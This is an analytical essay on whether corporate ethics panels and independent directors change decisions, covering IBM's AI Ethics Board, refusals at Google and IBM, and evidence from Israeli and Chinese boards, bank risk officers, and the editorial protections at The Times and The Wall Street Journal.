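IBM has reviewed customers' projects for longer than most AI companies. Its AI Ethics Board, an internal panel of executives and specialists, dates from 2019, and IBM (2024) described how the board worked over its first five years. Each business unit has employees called Focal Points, who look for ethical problems in proposed uses of AI. They handle simpler cases themselves and forward others to the board. The assessment covers the data involved, who will use the system and where, and whether someone could later put it to a different, harmful use. IBM then sets conditions on the project, which it calls guardrails.

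The procedure is sensible on paper. Its questions would have caught the main problem with the invented police contract, which is that the buyer is riskier than the software. Referral is again the weak point, because the Focal Points belong to the business units whose projects they screen, and the document doesn't cover what happens when one of them fails to forward a case. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board. IBM says the board provides "governance and decision-making", but doesn't say whether these leaders can reverse a refusal, or how many projects the board has reviewed, changed or rejected.

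The 2024 review reports no refused client, but the 2021 Reuters article that covered Google's credit decision also described a refusal at IBM. Early in the pandemic, a client asked for customised face recognition that would detect fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, who co-chaired the board, said it declined the request because manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy.

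The board seems to have changed that outcome, although the only account of the refusal comes from one of the people who made the decision. The decision was probably easy, because a cheaper, less intrusive alternative existed and IBM was losing interest in the market anyway. In June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition.

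### Formal power and outcome

The table arranges the cases by the reviewer's formal powers. The last column is a judgement based on the public evidence, least certain for Axon's drones and OpenAI.

| Case | Reviewer's formal power | Advice or vote | What the company did | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, face recognition, 2019 | Advice | Don't put it on body cameras yet | Agreed, then ran a trial in 2025 | The panel, with a chief executive who already had doubts |
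| Axon, Taser drones, 2022 | Advice | Eight to four against a police trial | Announced drones for schools, then paused | Resignations and public criticism |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | No known reviewer with power over the contract | None published | Let the contract expire | Staff |
| Google, credit decisions, 2020 | Internal committee that could turn deals down | Refused | Dropped the deal and avoided similar ones | The committee |
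| Google, classified work, 2026 | No published power over the contract | None published | Signed | Management |
| IBM, fever detection, 2020 | Internal board that could turn projects down | Refused | Declined the request | The board |
| Anthropic, Pentagon terms, 2026 | The trust elects directors and advises | None published | Refused two uses | The chief executive |
| OpenAI, Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Safety committee's approval right, of uncertain reach | None published | Signed, then amended | The chief executive, under public criticism |

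Of the reviewers, the internal committees at Google and IBM most clearly stopped deals. They were less independent than Axon's panel, but they worked inside the approval process, so a project could not easily go ahead without them. The sums at stake were also probably modest. In the disputes over military contracts, staff or the chief executive made the decision.

These cases are a poor sample of what reviewers do. For example, panels at several companies might object to 40 contracts, with management accepting 36 of the objections and overriding 4. Accepted objections usually stay private, because the customer's approach was confidential and nobody has a reason to publicise it, so outsiders might hear of only one. Overrides are more likely to lead to a resignation or a leak, so outsiders might hear of three. The public record would then show that three of four objections failed, although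 management accepted 90% of all 40.

Secrecy can also make reviewers look better than they are. When a panel approves a contract it should have refused, there is no public record of the mistake, and panel members rarely resign over their own mistakes. Companies also choose which refusals to reveal. Reuters learned of the decisions at Google and IBM by interviewing the companies' ethics chiefs, who had good reason to pick examples that made their committees look effective. ChapsVision, whose president says its panel has a veto, has not revealed any refusals.

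Contract size also skews the public record. Journalists and employees pay most attention to large military deals, which management has the most to lose by refusing and a reviewer is least likely to block. The record is therefore better evidence about those deals than about smaller ones, such as a $4 million sale to a foreign police force, which a committee could stop without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

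## Evidence from other boards on whether independent directors change decisions

AI companies rarely disclose how their reviewers decide, so the best evidence comes from boards whose minutes or votes researchers could read. The independent directors on these boards were in much the same position as an ethics director, because they had to accept or object to proposals that management wanted to carry out, although they weren't judging the ethics of customers.

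### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read the uncensored minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies for *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011). The government owned nine outright and about half of the other two. Each company's minutes covered one year between 2007 and 2009 and recorded what everyone said, so the researchers could compare each decision with what the chief executive had asked for.

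The boards made 1,422 decisions. They rejected management's proposal outright in 0.9% of them, or about 13, and partly rejected it in another 1.5%. Directors seldom disagreed with one another either. At the average company, at least one director opposed the others or abstained in 3.3% of decisions. (The paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but its tables put that rate at 2.5%.)

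Disagreement with management was especially rare on business matters, which would probably include a customer contract. Boards departed from management's proposal in 1% of 192 business decisions (about two), compared with 4.5% of decisions on finance and on personnel. The study's separate category for contracts covers the companies' purchases, not their sales.

Directors had more influence than these votes suggest. At the average company, they asked for more information on 8% of the items discussed, and on about another 8% they modified a proposal or developed their own policy. One board delayed an early-retirement plan until management explained which employees would qualify and whom it would hire to replace them, then approved the plan at its next meeting. An ethics director could likewise ask her colleagues to delay the police contract until somebody has found out how the force treats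 journalists.

Other objections did not show up in the vote. Two boards wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One told its chief executive to write a new budget. At the other, the chief executive said he considered the interference close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his original budget. Directors who still disagreed at the end of a discussion often voted with the majority.

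Some large decisions never came to a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the replacement and told the board afterwards. The directors voted on the legal papers two meetings later, when refusing would have meant undoing the deal. An ethics director who first sees a customer contract after the lawyers have finished it would be in nearly the same position.

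On these boards, meetings with a larger share of outside directors produced fewer requests for information and fewer initiatives. With only eleven companies, this may be due to which directors happened to sit on which boards, but it gives no support to the idea that independence by itself leads to closer scrutiny.

These directors were unusual because ministers appointed them, they earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on how well they or the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also leave out private conversations, in which a chief executive may learn that a proposal will fail and drop it.

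### Recorded dissent in China

Since 2004 China has required listed companies to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, along with the director's name and opinion. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every such case from 2004 to 2012 and found 859 proposals at 609 board meetings.

That is about 0.6% of all meetings. A survey they cite found that boards considered an average of 3.6 proposals per meeting, so independent directors dissented on roughly one proposal in 425. Boards still passed 92% of those proposals. About 70 proposals therefore failed after an independent director dissented, over nine years in a stock market that had nearly 2,500 companies by the end.

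The makeup of the boards explains much of this. The median board had nine members, three of them independent, so the independent directors could not block a proposal even by voting together. In about 70% of the disputed cases, only one independent director dissented. The 92% figure is therefore evidence about the effect of single votes rather than vetoes.

The Chinese data are better evidence of which directors object. Several directors voted on each proposal, so Jiang and colleagues could compare directors judging the same proposal. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, with odds nearly twice those of a mixed group that included consultants, engineers and retired people. The heads of other companies were the least likely. Directors dissented more if they were younger, had more press coverage or sat on more boards, and less if they shared a university, home province, military unit or former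 employer with the company's leaders.

Dissent also varied with tenure. Chinese independent directors can serve at most two three-year terms at a company, so those in their second term have no reappointment to lose. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal, and extra experience did not explain the gap. This is some of the best evidence for giving an ethics director one long, non-renewable term.

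Access to information may also affect who objects. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* argues that directors who are well connected to other boards can supplement the information they get from their own company. Independent research on a customer would do the same for an ethics director.

### Directors who owe someone their seat

An independent director may be reluctant to embarrass whoever appointed her, even if nobody pressures her. Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, studied the same Chinese boards through a different record, the joint written opinions that independent directors must issue on major company events. These opinions don't bind the company. The journal version reports that dissent was more likely once the chair who had appointed the director was gone, or in the 60 days before a chair's departure. The directors seem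 to have had doubts earlier and kept them to themselves. According to the working paper, even directors who did object usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly.

Jiang and colleagues also found less dissent at companies where the largest shareholder had a bigger stake or was the state. They found more dissent where the next nine shareholders' holdings were concentrated in a few hands, perhaps because those investors could support a director who opposed the largest one.

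Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani explain the reason in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), a law review article. An independent director who opposes a controlling shareholder may lose her seat, as the law professor could, and the outside investors she has protected have too few votes to keep her on the board. The usual tests of independence don't help, because they cover ties such as a job or a business relationship but not the fact that the controlling shareholder chose her. Bebchuk and Hamdani therefore want outside investors to have a say in appointing or keeping some of the directors.

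Their remedy was meant for a controlling shareholder who enriches himself at other investors' expense, and it fits an ethics director poorly. Founders and outside investors would both profit from the police contract, so a director who answered to the outside investors would still have reason to approve it. An ethics director would need the support of someone who doesn't gain from the sale, such as a charity or a trust.

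### After a director votes no

Chinese directors who dissented were somewhat less likely to keep their seats at the company concerned. Companies reappointed 44.6% of them, compared with 55.6% of directors who had not dissented, and 10.7% left before their term ended, compared with 7.1%. However, Jiang and colleagues found that within three years dissenters had gained an average of 0.15 more seats on other boards than fellow directors who had not dissented. The gain went mostly to less well-known directors.

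Other researchers are less sure that directors benefit from objecting. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found that vigilant directors tend to lose more directorships and gain no long-run reputational benefit. It suggests this is because companies prefer directors who are easier to manage. The two studies measured objections differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The more negative result seems more relevant to ethics directors, because few companies have such a post and nearly all of them would be hiring someone to review their own sales.

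Dissent seldom stopped the proposal, but it had consequences for the companies. In the week the dissent became public, press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% around the announcement, and new bank lending fell over the following year. The stock market regulator nearly always opened an investigation. Some of this would have happened without the dissenting vote, since directors are likely to object when a company is already in trouble. But the timing of the press coverage suggests that outsiders learned something from the dissent itself.

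These reactions depended on disclosure. An American ethics director who loses a vote on the police contract ordinarily has to keep the vote confidential, so journalists, banks and regulators wouldn't know to react. The yearly override count proposed for Google would come closest to the Chinese rule if it were made public.

Chinese directors also had a personal reason to object. In the cases Jiang and colleagues studied, regulators who punished a company also penalised 43.9% of its independent directors, and dissenting cut a director's risk of a penalty to about 31%. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a later study, found that directors were more likely to vote against management after a regulator had penalised a fellow director on another board for negligence. No regulator penalises an ethics director for approving a lawful sale that ends badly, so she risks less than a Chinese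 director does by approving a contract and probably risks more by opposing it.

### Two explanations for few refusals

As with ChapsVision, an ethics panel may have no recorded refusals because it is weak or because sales staff drop the customers they expect it to reject.

There is some sign of such early withdrawal in the Chinese votes. When Jiang and colleagues compared directors voting on the same proposal, those in their second term clearly dissented more. When they compared directors across different companies, the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. They attribute this to managers not bringing the worst proposals to directors who are ready to object. That is plausible, though companies whose directors stay for a second term might also be better run. Ma and Khanna make the related argument that Chinese boards have more reason to settle disputes beforehand because they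 must publish dissent. Boards elsewhere may therefore see more open disagreement than the Chinese figures suggest.

But early withdrawal can't explain every clean record. Suppose a salesman earns $20,000 in commission if the panel approves his contract and wastes $4,000 worth of work if it refuses. If the chance of approval is p, submitting the contract is worthwhile when:

**20,000p > 4,000(1 − p)**

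This holds whenever p is above one in six, so he should submit many contracts that the panel will probably refuse, and a strict panel would refuse a lot of them. A strict panel will refuse few contracts only if staff can predict its decisions well or if a refusal has much worse consequences for them than wasted time.

This gives outsiders a rough test. A panel that works from a list of banned countries is easy to predict, so a year without refusals needn't be a bad sign. A panel that applies a standard as broad as the United Nations Charter and never refuses anything is more likely to be weak. ChapsVision's panel uses both kinds of standard, so the test doesn't show whether it is weak.

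Companies could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. The table lists four records and what each would probably look like under the two explanations.

| Record | If the panel is weak | If staff drop doubtful contracts early |
|---|---|---|
| Sales enquiries that staff abandon before review | Nearly all abandoned for commercial reasons | Many abandoned because staff expected a refusal |
| First drafts compared with signed contracts | Few changes after the panel's questions | New limits on what the customer may do |
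| Contracts submitted after a strict member leaves | About the same as before | More doubtful ones |
| Outside experts' grading of a random sample of signed contracts | As many breaches as before the panel existed | Fewer breaches |

The last record is the most useful because it measures what the company sells instead of what the panel does. The first is the easiest to distort, since a salesman who lost a customer to a cheaper competitor could claim he turned the customer down for ethical reasons. The company would have to start collecting all four records before it creates the panel to have a baseline.

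Even then, signed contracts might improve for another reason, such as a new export law. A company with several sales regions could test for this by introducing the panel in a randomly chosen half of them first and in the rest a year later. If signed contracts improved during that year only in the regions with the panel, the panel would be the likely cause. No AI company is known to have tried this.

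### Risk officers at banks

Comparing companies that have an ethics panel with those that don't is harder, because companies decide for themselves whether to create one. A cautious chief executive is more likely to set up a panel and, even without one, more likely to turn away doubtful customers. That executive's company will look better than its competitors even if the panel does nothing. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company with alarming customers most needs a reassuring panel.

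A bank's chief risk officer is an in-house specialist whose job is to restrain colleagues who earn money by taking risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) rated the strength of risk management at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. Their index combined six measures of the risk officer and the board's risk committee, such as the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis. The published version extended the data to 1995–2010 and found that banks with stronger risk management later had smaller extreme losses on their shares and higher returns on assets.

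Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for each bank's size, profitability and other lasting characteristics, but they could not fully rule out that banks that had decided to be careful also gave their risk officers more authority. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, whether they wanted one or not. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer.

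*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. It compared banks that had to add a risk committee or risk officer with banks that already had one. It also compared banks just above the size threshold for each requirement with banks just below it. Neither comparison showed that committees or officers reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that officers increased it.

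Risk fell sharply after the law passed, but it also fell at the comparison banks. A bank that had appointed a risk officer in 2012 and compared its own risk before and after would have credited her with an improvement that had other causes. An AI company could easily make the same mistake about an ethics director who arrives during a public scandal.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk function had, and by their broad definition every bank in their sample had some kind of risk officer by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the job title, and they could not tell from public documents whether that person knew the subject or reported to the right people. Together, the results suggest that creating the post does little and that its authority may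 matter. *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, likewise found that certain board practices for setting how much risk to accept were associated with better performance.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also describe earlier studies with mixed results. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the risk officer reported to the board. Hines and Peters concluded that risk committees that financial institutions formed voluntarily were largely symbolic. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer, and attributed this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances afterwards. A contract veto could have the same effect if a sales manager stopped worrying about police customers because that was now the ethics director's job.

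An ethics director would also have a harder task than a risk officer, because banks measure their losses in money and usually discover them within a few years, while the director's company may never learn what the police did with its software.

### The Times and its national directors

Two newspaper groups have had independent bodies with a narrow right of approval, which is closer to a contract veto than an ordinary board's powers are. In 1981 Rupert Murdoch's News International bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*. The British government allowed the purchase without a competition inquiry, but set conditions that it was a criminal offence to break. The owner could appoint or dismiss an editor only if a majority of the papers' independent national directors agreed. These directors would also settle disputes between an editor and the owner, and new national directors needed their approval.

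Harold Evans became editor of *The Times* that year. In March 1982 Murdoch asked him to resign, and he did so after holding out for about a week. The national directors never voted on his dismissal because, legally, he had resigned.

Evans had strong formal protection only against dismissal, which the national directors could have refused to allow. They could not have made Murdoch work with him, and some of Evans's own senior staff wanted him gone. Evans later wrote that Murdoch had broken his promises of editorial independence, while Murdoch said the newsroom was close to revolt. On either account, staying would have meant running the newspaper against its owner's wishes.

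The Israeli minutes show a similar pattern. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive, or were doing so, in the year studied. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that boards had forced out at least two of the four, although the departures would have looked ordinary to the public. A count of formal dismissals would have left them out, along with Evans.

It happened again at *The Times* thirty years later. In December 2012 the editor, James Harding, told his staff that the company had made clear it wanted a new editor, and that he had agreed to go. This time the national directors used their power over the next appointment, and in January 2013 they withheld approval of the company's choices for *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*, John Witherow and Martin Ivens, because they feared the owner meant to merge them.

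After the national directors declined to approve the two men, the company made them acting editors. They ran the papers for about eight months, until the directors approved them in September. The directors used the delay to press for assurances that the papers would stay separate.

In 2019 the government loosened the conditions, letting the two papers share more staff and resources. In 2022, at the owner's request, the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, released the company from the remaining undertakings, which ended the legal backing for the national directors' approval right. That backing had lasted 41 years, longer than the 25 years for which Ben & Jerry's directors could choose their own successors.

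### The Dow Jones committee

Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in 2007. The Bancroft family, which controlled most of the votes at Dow Jones, worried about the newspaper's independence, so the sale agreement created a special committee of five outsiders. Dow Jones needed the committee's approval to appoint or remove the *Journal*'s managing editor, the head of its opinion pages and the managing editor of the Dow Jones news agency.

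The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned in April 2008, about four months after the sale closed. He told his staff that the new owners should choose their own editor, and he became a consultant to News Corporation. The committee learned that he was leaving only after he had agreed to go, and complained that it should have heard earlier. In May it approved Murdoch's candidate, Robert Thomson, to succeed Brauchli.

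By then the committee had little choice. It could have rejected Thomson, but the *Journal* needed an editor and the previous one no longer wanted the job. The committee also relied on the editor to report problems, but the company could offer him good terms to leave quietly. A stronger rule would have required the company to notify the committee before discussing any departure and let the committee interview the editor alone before he signed anything.

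The committee survived and still had some uses. During the 2011 scandal over phone hacking at Murdoch's British newspapers, it said publicly that it had seen no sign of similar conduct at Dow Jones. That statement was useful only if journalists trusted the committee enough to tell it about misconduct, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they did.

### Customer contracts compared with editors and board votes

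Sales has a close equivalent to the way both editors left. A veto over "signing a contract with a police force" covers only that legal event, and management can reach the same result by running a free six-month pilot, extending an old contract month by month, or selling to a reseller that supplies the police. The pilot is like appointing an acting editor, because by the time the ethics director votes, officers have learned the software, the force has loaded its records into it, and a refusal takes away something the customer already uses. Her veto should therefore apply from the customer's first access, whether or not the customer pays.

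In other respects, a contract veto is harder to exercise than a right to approve editors. A newspaper changes its editor a few times in a decade, and the industry notices. The hypothetical company signs 200 contracts a year and announces few of them. Its ethics director therefore depends on others to refer contracts for review, whereas the Dow Jones committee could at least read about Brauchli's departure in the press.

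The ethics director would have one advantage over the people appointed to protect newspaper editors, because she doesn't need the cooperation of those she is protecting. Evans and Brauchli could defeat the purpose of the approval right by resigning. Journalists whom the police might watch can't give up the ethics director's veto in return for a consulting contract. Management would have to pressure the director herself, so her resignation should not allow the customer contract to go ahead. The company could require her successor to review any sale that was pending when she left.

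The Chinese share-price figures probably don't apply to ethics directors at all. Directors there mostly objected to acquisitions, deals with the owner's other companies and doubtful accounts, all of which could cost outside shareholders money, so investors had reason to side with the director when the news came out. An ethics director who opposes the police contract wants shareholders to give up about $40 million in company value. If her objection became public, the shares might fall because investors feared she would succeed.

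The difference at banks between having a specialist present and giving her authority is more likely to carry over, because it depends on how colleagues treat a specialist, not on her specialty. The effect of resignations may also carry over, as it apparently did at Axon, but only for reviewers whose departure the public would notice. To judge whether its own ethics director has any authority, a company could check how often the sales team asks for her opinion before promising the customer anything.
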